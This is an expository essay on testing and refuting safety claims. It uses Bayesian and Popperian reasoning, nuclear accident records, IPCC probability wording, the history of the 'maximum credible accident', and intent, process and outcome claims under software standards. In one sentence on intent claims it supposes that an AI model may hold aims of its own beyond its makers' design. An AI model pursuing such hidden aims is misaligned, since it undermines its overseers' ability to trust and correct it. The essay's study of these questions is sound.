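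When engineers can't test a claim, they can sometimes redesign the system so that they don't need the claim. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini reported British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were dismayed to find a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion demands for the protection system of a proposed British reactor. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need 3 billion demands without a failure.

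## Refutation or degrees of disconfirmation

A rejection rule gives a yes-or-no verdict, in which the claim stands until the data cross a threshold. Many statisticians and some safety engineers prefer to ask how confident people should be in the claim after each new piece of evidence. They use Bayes' theorem to answer.

### The Bayesian argument

The argument's first premise is that people are seldom certain of a safety claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that a top-level claim is usually a flat statement, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", although developers can rarely make it unequivocally. The second premise is that evidence against a safety claim rarely contradicts it outright, because bad luck or a mistaken observation could also explain the evidence.

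If both premises are true, even evidence that counts against a claim will usually not refute it. Bayesians conclude that we should instead ask how much the evidence ought to lower our confidence in the claim.

The *prior* is the probability someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability she should give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if a stated rival is true. When the claim and its rival are the only two possibilities, Bayes's theorem says:

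posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the claim's probability divided by the rival's. Suppose a mechanic is 90% confident that the shuttle's brakes are sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. A warning light comes on in 2% of checks when the brakes are sound and in 40% when they are worn, so the likelihood ratio when it comes on is 1/20. If she sees the light, her odds should fall to 0.45 to 1, or about 31% confidence.

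Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, recommends that engineers concentrate on likelihoods, because it is easier to judge how probable a test result is if the software is correct than how probable it is that the software is correct, given the result. A high posterior may also reflect only a high prior. In one of his examples, evidence that a specification was testable made little difference to the posterior but raised a measure comparing the two likelihoods from 0.49 to 0.76.

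### Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years

*Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) reports that, before 2011, an often-cited figure for the rate of severe accidents was one in 100,000 years for each operating reactor. We can compare this with a rival figure of one in 3,000, the historical rate that *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster*, also by Downer, attributes to the physicist M. V. Ramana.

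Carnegie Endowment (2012) counts three severe accidents at civilian nuclear plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, estimates that the world's reactors had run for 14,572 reactor-years (about 14,500) by the time of Fukushima.

If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When we expect μ accidents, the probability of exactly *k* is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. The two hypotheses then give:

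- One in 100,000: we expect 0.145 accidents, and the probability of exactly three is 0.00044.
- One in 3,000: we expect 4.83 accidents, and the probability of exactly three is 0.150.

The record is therefore about 340 times more probable under the rival. Someone who began 99% confident in the claim and gave the remaining 1% to the rival had odds of 99 to 1 in its favor. Dividing by 340 leaves odds of 0.29 to 1, so her confidence should fall to about 23%.

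Someone who starts with a prior of 0.99999 has odds of 99,999 to 1. After the same three accidents, the odds are still about 290 to 1, a posterior above 0.99.

### Extreme priors

An extreme prior can protect a claim from refutation even when the person who holds it follows Bayes' rule. The second person accepted the accident reports, used the same formula as the first and lowered her confidence by the correct amount, yet her belief is practically unchanged. She would have to see another record just as bad, with three more severe accidents, before she thought the claim more likely false than true. With a prior of exactly 1, no number of accidents would change her mind, because the claim gives every number some probability.

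Extreme confidence that the accident rate is small is harder to overturn than a claim that accidents are impossible. Raju reports that a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident there at "1-in-infinity". Taken literally, that is a chance of zero, so one accident would refute it.

Bayes's theorem allows a prior of 0.99999, so any objection to it has to come from elsewhere. The obvious objection is that the claimed rate comes from a risk assessment, which can be wrong. Raju gives the example of Fukushima, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a year and they failed independently, the chance that 12 would fail together would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Anyone with a prior of 0.99999 has to believe that this kind of error invalidates fewer than one assessment in 100,000.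 Nobody has the track record to support that, and even 0.99 looks too high. Downer argues that a calculation would have to be exceptionally convincing to stay credible after an event it made so improbable, and he calls nuclear risk calculations "contested at best".

### Objections to the calculation

Critics can object that the rival rate, one in 3,000, was fitted to the record. A hypothesis chosen after seeing the data can always be made to fit them. The rate comes from Ramana's article reprinted in The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012), which counted severe accidents at five reactors in close to 15,000 reactor-years. For three accidents, the best-fitting constant rate is one in 4,833, which would raise the ratio from 340 to its maximum of about 510.

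One way to meet the objection is to use a rival estimate published before the accidents. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) cites the Rasmussen report, a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The ratio against this rival is about 70 to 1, which lowers a prior of 0.99 to 0.59. The objection weakens the result considerably, but the record still counts against the claim.

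The record is also much weaker evidence against more modest claims. According to National Geographic's *Nuclear Crisis in Japan*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2004 gave an average of one core accident in 10,000 reactor-years for the generation of reactors that includes Fukushima's. The same three accidents favour the rival rate of one in 3,000 over the IAEA's figure by only about 1.3 to 1.

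The number of accidents is also in dispute. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) found no authoritative and comprehensive public record, and describes the definition of a nuclear accident as fuzzy. Rose and Sweeting count four core melts in power reactors because they include one in Britain in 1967. The table changes only the count and keeps the two rates and the 14,500 reactor-years fixed.

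| Accidents counted | Ratio against the claim | Prior of 0.99 falls to | Prior of 0.99999 falls to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 340 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.997 |
| 4 (the same, plus Britain in 1967) | 11,000 to 1 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 5 (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, three reactors at Fukushima) | 380,000 to 1 | 0.0003 | 0.21 |

Each extra accident multiplies the ratio by 33, because the rival rate is 33 times the claimed one. A loose definition of "severe accident" would therefore let either side choose its result.

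Raju thinks Fukushima should count as three accidents, since all three reactors contributed to the total reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting count it as one because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Raju's reason is good if the aim is to estimate how often a reactor melts down. But the Poisson formula assumes that accidents are independent, and these were not, so the figure of 380,000 greatly overstates the evidence.

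The formula also assumes that every reactor has the same accident rate, although plants differ in age, design and management. Rose and Sweeting found that the yearly rate of known incidents and accidents of all sizes fell from about 0.01 per reactor in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. If the risk lies mainly in old plants, the three accidents could refute a claim about the world average but tell us little about a new design. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) narrows the comparison to mainly Western second-generation plants and estimates their rate of core damage from lesser events that could have led to such damage.

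Raju tried to answer the objection for new designs. The French company Areva claimed that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage about once in 1.4 million years. Raju assumed that accident rates fall exponentially as the industry gains experience, and he counted Fukushima as a single accident. He still put the probability that Areva's figure is right at about one in 100 billion. He concluded that the record is overwhelming evidence against the industry's method of risk assessment.

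That seems too strong. His model allows accident rates to have fallen by at most a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors, while Areva's figure is more than 500 times lower than the average rate in his data. He therefore gives zero prior probability to an improvement as large as the one Areva claims. This is an extreme prior in the critic's favor, though he says readers can choose another limit. Assessors' estimates for older plants, such as the Rasmussen report's, also fit the record much better than the figures for new plants. Areva's figure may well be far too low, but accidents at other kinds of reactor cannot establish this with odds of 100 billion to one.

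### What a rescuing assumption costs

Bayesians can also say what happens when someone saves a claim by blaming something else. Suppose the shuttle's log shows that it braked late. The town was 90% confident that the shuttle always brakes on time and 99% confident that the log's clock was accurate, and it regards the two as independent. If the log shows only that they cannot both be true, the probability that the shuttle always brakes on time becomes

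p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

where *p* is the prior for the claim and *a* is the prior for the clock. This comes to about 0.08, so the shuttle takes most of the blame. If the clock was a cheap one that the town trusted only 60%, the answer is 0.78, and blaming the clock is reasonable. The philosopher Michael Strevens, who gave a Bayesian account of such auxiliary hypotheses, likewise concluded that the more probable an assumption was beforehand, the less blame it should take.

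Each excuse needed to rescue a claim therefore lowers the prior probability of the whole story. If the company needs a faulty clock for one incident, a mislabelled file for another and a confused witness for a third, and each had an independent one in ten chance, the three together had a prior probability of one in a thousand. The same calculation applies to the explanations that people offered after Fukushima. But it works only if people estimate the priors honestly, and they tend to find an excuse more plausible once they need it. Maintenance records from before the incident, showing how often such clocks fail, are a better guide than the company's opinion afterwards.

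Popper instead asks whether a rescuing assumption has new consequences that someone can check. Suppose a company blames a faulty clock. Clocks of this type often fail, but the company has scrapped this one. A Bayesian could accept the excuse because it was probable anyway, while a Popperian would object that nobody can now test it. The objection matters in a safety investigation because a company that can rely on plausible but untestable excuses has little reason to keep its clocks for inspection.

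### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can often justify part of a prior but not all of it. For example, they may have good grounds for 90% confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, but may not know how often it would fail if it had one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the part they can justify and makes the least favourable assumption about the rest.

Rushby describes a result of this kind by Strigini and his colleague Andrey Povyakalo. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the shuttle's emergency-stop software is fault-free, and it has worked on all of its first 1,000 demands. A fault that causes failure on nearly every demand would already have shown up, and one that almost never causes failure probably won't show up in the next 1,000. The worst case is a fault that causes about one failure in 1,400 demands. Even then, the probability that the software will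 work on the next 1,000 demands is 97%, and no other assumption about how often faulty software fails gives a lower figure.

Rushby uses this reasoning to explain how regulators can certify an airliner after perhaps a thousand test flights, though the type may go on to make a hundred million. Initially, they need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

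The same method lowers the posterior in the reactor calculation from 0.23 to 0.16. We keep the prior of 0.99 for the claim but assign the other 0.01 to the alternative that lowers the posterior most, which is the best-fitting rate of one in 4,833.

Conservative inference limits how much people can gain from convenient assumptions about the rest of the prior, but it doesn't show whether the 90% or the 99% was justified, and that is hard to determine. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a safety case fragment with only seven components required 99.3% confidence in each component. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. One worry was that nobody can reliably reduce a body of qualitative evidence to a single number.

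### Severe tests

Popper's more basic objection was that a high probability is the wrong goal. The less a claim rules out, the more probable it is, so a company that must show 95% confidence can get there by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues describe this choice between a strong claim that earns less confidence and a weaker claim that earns more. Choosing the weaker claim is fine as long as everyone can see how much weaker it is, but executives may remember the 95% and forget which claim it applied to.

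The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed Popper's idea of a severe test into an account of statistical evidence. On her view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Unlike Popper, she thinks passing such a test is a positive reason to accept the claim, which is closer to what a regulator needs. Her account also doesn't require assigning the claim a prior probability.

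Many reassuring safety records fail this requirement. Raju quotes Indian officials who called their reactors' safety record "impeccable", and calculates that even if the true rate were one major accident in 1,000 reactor-years, India would still have had a two-thirds chance of completing its 394 reactor-years without one. The Rasmussen report mentioned some 200 reactor-years without a fuel-melting accident, alongside its estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. If the true rate had been ten times higher, the chance of an equally clean record would still have been about 90%.

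"No evidence of harm" therefore means little unless someone has searched in a way that was likely to find it. Suppose the shuttle brakes late about once in every 50 hours, and a reviewer watches 100 hours of video. If she catches nine late stops out of ten, she has an 83% chance of finding at least one. If the camera angle is so poor that she catches only one in twenty, her chance is about 10%. A reviewer who finds nothing can truthfully report no evidence of late braking in either case, but only the first report gives much reason to believe the shuttle brakes on time.

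A Bayesian would agree. Compared with the rival hypothesis of one late stop in 50 hours, the first clean report favours the claim by about 6 to 1 and the second by only 1.1 to 1. The two approaches differ more over how people choose what to test and report. If the company runs ten braking tests and publishes the best, the other nine matter under Mayo's standard, because a procedure that reports only the best of ten would probably produce a good result even with bad brakes. A Bayesian who knows about the other nine can allow for them, but can also apply the formula without asking whether other tests were run.

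By Mayo's standard, the reactor record is good evidence against a rate of one in 100,000 but not a severe test of one in 3,000, because that figure came from the record and could hardly have failed to fit it. Rose and Sweeting, who count four core melts, give a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, so we can be sure that the claimed rate was too low but still very unsure of the true rate.

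### What each standard demands beforehand

A Popperian wants anyone who makes a claim to say, before seeing the data, what observation would refute it. For a claim about probability, this means setting a rejection rule, which requires a threshold but no rival hypothesis or prior probability. Raju mentions that Boeing expected the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 airliner to vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, and that it happened twice in 52,000. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about one in 74,000, which is low enough to reject the estimate without comparing it to another.

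A Bayesian test of a claim requires a specific rival claim and the probability of each possible result under both. This takes more work than setting a threshold for refutation, but it lets people combine pieces of evidence that are each too weak to cross a threshold alone. For example, if three independent signs are each five times more probable with worn brakes than with sound ones, all three together are 125 times more probable with worn brakes.

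We can't apply either standard to "the shuttle is designed to avoid credible pedestrian hazards". The claim is too vague to rule out any collision, so no collision can refute it. It also doesn't give any collision a probability, so there is no likelihood to put into the ratio, and switching to degrees of confidence doesn't make such a vague claim testable.

For claims that give probabilities, a Bayesian can meet the Popperian demand by also stating how low her confidence would have to fall before she gave the claim up. Suppose she would give up the claimed rate of one accident per 100,000 reactor-years once she thought it less likely than the rival rate of one per 3,000. Over 14,500 reactor-years, she would have to give it up at the third accident if her prior was 0.99, and at the fifth if it was 0.99999. If she publishes her prior, the rival rate and her threshold in advance, anyone can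 work out how many accidents would change her mind, and can object before the first accident that the number is too high.

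## Hedged wording and the qualifier "credible"

Few companies publish a threshold at which they would give up a safety claim. They are more likely to tell the public that their system "should" be safe, that they are "confident" in it, or that the risk is "very low". All these hedges soften a claim, but they differ in how they affect what evidence could refute it.

### What a hedge does to a plain claim

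One report of the shuttle touching someone in its lane refutes the plain claim "the shuttle stops before touching anyone in its lane". The table shows what would still refute the claim after the company hedges it.

| Hedged claim | What would still refute it |
| --- | --- |
| "The shuttle can stop in time" | Proof that it is physically unable to, for instance because it has no brakes |
| "The shuttle may not always stop in time" | Nothing that happens on the road |
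| "The shuttle should stop in time" | Read as a forecast, a long run of collisions; read as a statement of duty, nothing that happens on the road |
| "We are confident that the shuttle stops in time" | An email showing that the managers doubted it |
| "We have no evidence that the shuttle fails to stop in time" | A report of such a failure, already in the company's files |
| "The risk of the shuttle touching someone is very low" | A collision on nearly every trip, but no agreed lower rate |

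Adding a modal verb to a plain claim removes most or all of the observations that could refute it. A claim that uses "should" is especially hard to refute because the word can express either a prediction or an obligation. Passengers who hear that the shuttle should stop will probably take this as a prediction, but after a collision the company can reply that the shuttle should indeed have stopped, meaning that it ought to have.

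A report of belief is a claim about the speaker rather than the shuttle. If the managers were sincere, "we are confident that the shuttle stops in time" was true when they said it, even if the shuttle runs someone over the next day. Their emails might show that they lied about their confidence, but that is a different failing from running a shuttle with bad brakes.

When a company says it has no evidence of failures, it is describing only what it has found. If a collision happens tomorrow, the company will have to stop saying this, but today's statement won't become false. How reassuring the statement is depends on how hard anyone looked for failures.

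Degree words such as "adequate" and "very low" do not change what a claim is about, but they make it unclear what the claim rules out. Everyone would agree that a collision on every trip contradicts "very low", but people may disagree about one collision in 10,000 trips. Aviation guidance avoids this problem by attaching a figure to "extremely improbable".

*The Reactor-Site Criteria*, a history of how American regulators decided where reactors could be built, recounts that in 1956 a member of Congress asked whether the Shippingport reactor would endanger people living nearby. Willard Libby, of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated reactors, replied that regulators checked that designers had taken "all reasonable precautions", and that there would always be a "reasonable distance" between a reactor and major centres of population. In practice, "reasonable" meant that regulators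 would use their judgement until they had numbers from experience.

When the AEC proposed some distances in 1959, the industry complained that the wording was vague and the numbers were too rigid. A manager at Commonwealth Edison said he couldn't tell whether his company's Dresden reactor was "large", while an executive at Consolidated Edison did not want to be tied to figures that might soon be out of date. The AEC withdrew the proposal.

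### How readers interpret "very unlikely"

A writer can keep a degree word such as "likely" and publish a scale that defines it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, does this. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability terms as its scale defines them. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability it was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the wording. One group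 saw only the sentences. A second could also open the IPCC's scale at any time. The other two saw a numerical range beside the term in each sentence, the official range for one group and a narrower one for the other.

Among the volunteers who saw only the sentences, 3% gave a range for "very likely" that fell entirely within the official one. Access to the scale raised this to 6%. Readers also interpreted the extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale. In the two groups whose sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the official maximum.

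Printing numbers beside the words helped, but not enough. It lowered the median for "very unlikely" to 17% and reduced the share of best estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained a "not", which may have caused some of the remaining confusion, but Budescu and his colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

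The result also holds outside Illinois. Budescu, Por and colleagues collected 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, even with the figures in front of them. Budescu told them that people's own opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers.

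These differences affect what would refute a safety claim. Suppose the shuttle company tells each of twenty towns that its shuttle is "very unlikely" to hit anyone in the first year, and shuttles then hit people in six of them. If "very unlikely" means at most 10% and the towns are independent, the chance of collisions in six or more towns is about 1%, which is a good reason to reject the claim. But someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean one in three would have expected collisions in six or seven towns and would see no reason to reject it.

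A published number is therefore useful even if many readers misunderstand it and get the wrong impression of the risk, because anyone who checks the claim a year later can look up what the company committed to.

The event being predicted also needs a definition. The volunteers in Illinois gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of the first event may have affected how people read the word, and they recommend defining events as precisely as possible. If a company claims a 2% risk of a "serious incident" without defining the term, it can still decide after each collision whether the injuries were serious.

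Verbal hedges can nonetheless be honest. The IPCC chose words partly because its authors disagreed and partly because some uncertainties are hard to measure, so a single figure would have overstated what anyone knew. Budescu and his colleagues accept this reasoning, and hold that a statement should be as precise as the evidence for it. A numerical range can meet that standard. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow the standard range when the data justify it, for instance by writing "Likely (65%-75%)". A shuttle company unsure of its collision rate could similarly say that it expects one to ten collisions per million trips. Eleven collisions in the first 10,000 trips would refute this range as surely as they would refute a single figure.

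### The maximum credible accident

"Credible" is a degree word, because it implies an accident is likely enough to worry about. It also resembles a report of belief, because a credible accident is literally one somebody can believe in.

The word "credible" became important in nuclear regulation because of a dispute over how far reactors should be from cities. In the late 1940s, American regulators assumed a worst case in which half of a reactor's radioactive fission products escaped with nothing to contain them. They calculated the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, as 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. A small 10-megawatt reactor needed one mile, and a large power station would have needed about 17.

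Power companies wanted to build closer to their customers, and designers began to enclose reactors in steel or concrete containment buildings. According to *The Reactor-Site Criteria*, this left regulators with a dilemma. If they planned for the worst conceivable accident, only sites hundreds of miles from populated areas were likely to be suitable. If they assumed that enough safety equipment could deal with any accident, they could accept any site. They compromised by planning for the *maximum credible accident*, which they defined as the most hazardous release that a single equipment failure or operating error could cause.

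For the most common type of reactor, this was the complete rupture of a large pipe. The cooling water would escape as steam, the fuel would melt, and about 16% of the fission products would enter the containment building. Regulators assumed that the building would hold, apart from a leak of 0.1% a day. They could then calculate how far away someone would have to be to receive no more than 25 rem in the first two hours. At the time, that dose was considered acceptable for a radiation worker once in a lifetime.

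In a 1959 report quoted in *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019), the US Atomic Energy Commission complained that companies' estimates of their maximum credible accidents varied widely. The Commission attributed some of this variation to differences between reactors, but more of it to differences in engineers' judgement.

The regulators knew they might have overlooked an accident. They also deleted the phrase "maximum credible accident" from their 1961 proposal but kept the release of radioactive material that it stood for. NRC's *Comments on Site Criteria* (1961) collects the letters about the proposal. Researchers on a project at the University of Michigan's law school could not see how anyone could identify a "maximum believable accident" as precisely as the rule required. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum noted that Clifford Beck, a senior AEC official,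 had recently used the term "maximum credible accident" for an accident based on similar assumptions. The Forum thought that accident should be considered merely hypothetical, because the maximum credible accident depends on each reactor's design.

The proposal also had an objective for worse accidents, which were "not normally considered credible". If one happened, the number of deaths "should not be catastrophic". Atomics International, a reactor manufacturer, objected that both phrases were open to a wide range of subjective interpretation. Parillo notes that the final rule of 1962 omitted this objective. But the rule still made some allowance for accidents that regulators did not consider credible, by requiring extra distance from large towns because accidents worse than the assumed one were conceivable, though highly improbable.

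### How meltdowns became incredible

That allowance shrank over the next decade, as *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes. In 1966, experts reviewing two large reactors realised that a melted core might break through the containment building. In the maximum credible accident, the core melted but the building stayed intact, and it now appeared that this might not be possible in a large reactor.

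Regulators could have assumed that the containment building would fail in a meltdown. Instead, an Atomic Energy Commission task force endorsed the industry's proposal to make emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible. A meltdown had been part of the "maximum credible accident", but it stopped being classed as credible just after experts discovered that it could be much worse than they had thought.

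The AEC also tightened its requirements for backup cooling, so this was more than a change of wording. But it moved its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling, and an industry body argued that nobody needed to study extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". The judgement that meltdowns were incredible became a reason not to study them, which made regulators less likely to learn what a meltdown would do if the judgement was wrong.

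The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) left the most severe accidents, which it called "Class 9", out of its environmental impact statements. It put their probability at about one in 100 million and considered this too low to be credible. The Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support the claim with more than judgement.

Downer, drawing on earlier scholars, gives a political explanation for the separation of credible accidents from hypothetical ones. Western governments had committed themselves to nuclear power, but official studies found that an accident could have severe consequences, so regulators began to emphasise how unlikely accidents were. The history of the siting rules suggests a more practical origin, since regulators needed an accident to base their calculations on. Events later in the 1960s fit Downer's explanation better. Wellock reports that the AEC had estimated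 in 1957 that a major accident could kill 3,400 people. When researchers updated the study for larger reactors, the figures were even worse, and the AEC did not publish them.

Downer quotes a former safety director of British Nuclear Fuels as saying, "once an accident becomes inconceivable, as far as I am concerned it is impossible". People who think this way have little reason to prepare for such an accident. When the reactors at Fukushima failed in 2011, operators had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. The dosimeters on site could not display the radiation levels workers faced, and the emergency plans did not mention using seawater to cool the core.

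### When an incredible accident happens

If the shuttle hits a man who steps out from behind a van, and the company's engineers never thought of that hazard, the company can call the collision unforeseeable and conclude that the hazard was not credible. It can then still claim to have protected people against every credible hazard.

This reasoning is circular, because the only evidence that the hazard was not credible is that the engineers didn't consider it. The worse the engineers are at thinking of hazards, the fewer collisions can refute their claim. People in the street depend on the engineers' foresight as much as on the brakes, but a failure of foresight never counts against the company.

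After the Fukushima accident, David King, the British government's former chief scientific adviser, called the natural disaster that caused it "an extremely unlikely event". *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) argues that anyone who defends nuclear power this way is implying that the industry failed to anticipate this one event but has anticipated all the others. The paper also disputes that the tsunami was so improbable. Geologists knew that a similar one had struck the area in 869, and their data suggested that such waves return about once in a thousand years.

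King's description shows how much a degree word can cover. A thousand-year wave is very unlikely in any particular year, but the chance of at least one in forty years of operation is about 4%. Wellock reports that AEC staff had informally set a limit of one in ten million for any single accident scenario. If we take this as a yearly limit, a thousand-year wave that disables a reactor's cooling exceeds it by a factor of ten thousand. By that standard the wave was a credible hazard, even though it surprised people.

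### Why every analysis has to stop somewhere

Engineers can't analyse everything that might happen. Nobody expects the shuttle company to explain what it would do if a meteorite hit the shuttle, and working that out would leave engineers less time for more likely hazards, such as parked vans.

Philip Sporn of American Electric Power defended the concept of the credible accident in his comments on the 1961 proposal. He saw no alternative to having experts decide conservatively which accidents were plausible enough to consider, and basing the safety decision on those. He argued that the rule would give officials very little guidance if they then had to add an undefined margin for accidents that no expert considered credible. Oak Ridge National Laboratory similarly objected to requiring designers to prevent a catastrophe in some "incredible unspecified accident".

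Sporn was right that experts have to draw a line, but this doesn't justify leaving its position vague. His complaint about an undefined margin also applies to an undefined boundary, since a critic of the shuttle company would struggle to test a claim that relies on either. Oak Ridge wanted the AEC to specify which incredible accident designers had to consider and what radiation doses would be acceptable if it happened.

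The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer tried to make the line between credible and incredible accidents matter less. According to Wellock, Farmer proposed in 1967 that regulators examine a whole range of accidents and limit the probability of each size of release, with especially strict limits for the largest. Under such a scheme, analysts do not stop considering an accident just because someone has judged it slightly less likely. But they can only include accidents they have thought of, so Farmer's method still needs some way to deal with unforeseen ones.

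### A test for "credible"

"Credible" is a legitimate qualifier only if the company fixes the boundary between credible and incredible hazards before anything goes wrong. The company must also accept that an event outside the boundary can be evidence that the boundary was wrong.

A company can define "credible" with a frequency, a list or a procedure. For example, it might count a hazard as credible if it arises more than once in a million trips. This threshold is clear, but the company can get around it by dividing hazards into smaller ones. If children run out from behind parked vans once in 200,000 trips, the hazard is credible. If the company divides it into ten equally common hazards, one for each street on the route, each arises once in two million trips and none counts as credible. The company should therefore also limit the total frequency of all the hazards it leaves out.

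People must also estimate the frequencies, and their estimates can differ enormously. Wellock's example is a reactor whose emergency shutdown system fails when needed. All four American reactor manufacturers argued that this was not credible, and one of them, General Electric, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Other experts' estimates ranged from one in 100 to one in 10,000. A frequency boundary is useful only if people can check the estimates against evidence, such as records of how often shutdown systems have failed in tests.

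Anyone can check a list to see whether the company considered a hazard, as long as the list is dated and the company cannot quietly change it. A procedure can cover hazards that nobody has listed, but its wording may be ambiguous. For example, the AEC's definition of the maximum credible accident covered any accident that a single failure could cause. At a reactor in West Germany, one type of defect disabled the relays that should have triggered an emergency shutdown. An engineer applying the AEC's definition would have had to decide whether this was one failure or several, which isn't obvious.

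The AEC's siting rule did fairly well on the first part of the test, because the AEC published the release it assumed and the method for calculating distances from it. The rule did worse on the second part. Experts' finding that a meltdown could break the containment building should have counted against the assumption that the building would hold. The AEC required more reliable cooling, but it then treated meltdowns as not credible without a good way to find out whether they were.

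The shuttle company could pass both parts of the test by splitting its claim in two. The first claim would be that the shuttle stops without touching anyone in every situation on a dated list. The second would be that situations missing from the list lead to a collision on fewer than one trip in a million. One failed track test would refute the first claim. For the second, the company could adopt a rejection rule in advance, agreeing to withdraw the claim if an unlisted situation led to a collision in the first 10,000 trips, even if nobody could have foreseen the hazard.

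## Claims about intent and process in place of outcomes

Even if the shuttle company precisely defined "credible", its claim that the shuttle is "designed to avoid" credible hazards would still describe only what the engineers were trying to do.

An *intent claim* is about what a system's makers designed or meant it to do. A *process claim* is an assertion by the makers that they followed prescribed steps or a standard. An *outcome claim* is about what the system does or what harm occurs. A company could make all three kinds of claim about the same brakes.

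| Kind | Claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | "We designed the shuttle to stop for pedestrians" | Design records with no provision for pedestrians |
| Process | "We developed the shuttle's software to standard S" | An audit that finds a required step missing |
| Outcome | "The shuttle stops for pedestrians" | A collision with a pedestrian |

No collision can refute the intent claim. If the system is an AI model, the claim also leaves out any aims the model may have of its own. The process claim is slightly easier to refute, because a collision may prompt an audit that finds a programmer skipped a review. But its truth depends on whether anyone skipped a review, not on how many people the shuttle hits.

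Companies can have honest reasons for preferring claims about intent and process. They know what they intended and which steps they took, but they can only estimate how a shuttle will behave. However, a passenger who hears that a company developed its shuttle "to the international safety standard" will probably take this as a claim about what will happen to her.

### From following a standard to being safe

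Getting from the process claim to the conclusion the passenger cares about takes three premises:

1. The company followed standard S when it developed the braking software.
2. Following standard S produces software with some property P. For instance, the software does what its written requirements specify.
3. On this route, software with property P keeps collisions below the limit that the town has accepted.

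An audit of the company's files can check the first premise but can't establish the other two, which are claims about the world and carry most of the risk of error. Suppose the town is certain of the first premise, 90% confident of the second, and 80% confident of the third if the second is true. The argument supports only 72% confidence in its conclusion, and no audit of the files can raise that figure.

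People often leave the second premise unstated, even in the standard itself. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, note that ISO 26262, a standard for the electronics in road vehicles, offers guidance to "help avoid" risks, and they ask what that means. The guidance for airliner software, DO-178B (1992) and now DO-178C, has five levels, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software whose failure would not affect the aircraft or the pilots' workload. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, quote a warning in DO-178B that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate".

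IEC 61508, a general safety standard, pairs its safety integrity levels with failure rates. For systems that run continuously, the highest level corresponds to at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and developers who aim for it must follow a more rigorous process. But the committee's choice of that process doesn't show that following it achieves the failure rate. Habli and colleagues quote Felix Redmill's observation that the choice of process for each level rests on "value judgements".

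The third premise can fail even when the first two hold. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives the example of guidance software that was dependable on the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it on Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the operating environment no longer held, and the rocket failed catastrophically. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, mentions a Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw. Its software had correctly implemented requirements that specified unsafe behaviour in circumstances nobody had foreseen. He reports that most of the computer-related airliner incidents in one compendium were of this kind.

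### Do standards deliver what they promise?

Graydon and Holloway of NASA compare reliance on an untested standard to an experiment in which developers build software, put it into use and only then find out whether it is safe. If nobody has planned what data to collect, the experiment is also unlikely to show whether the standard works. In 2014 they held a workshop on how to plan such an experiment.

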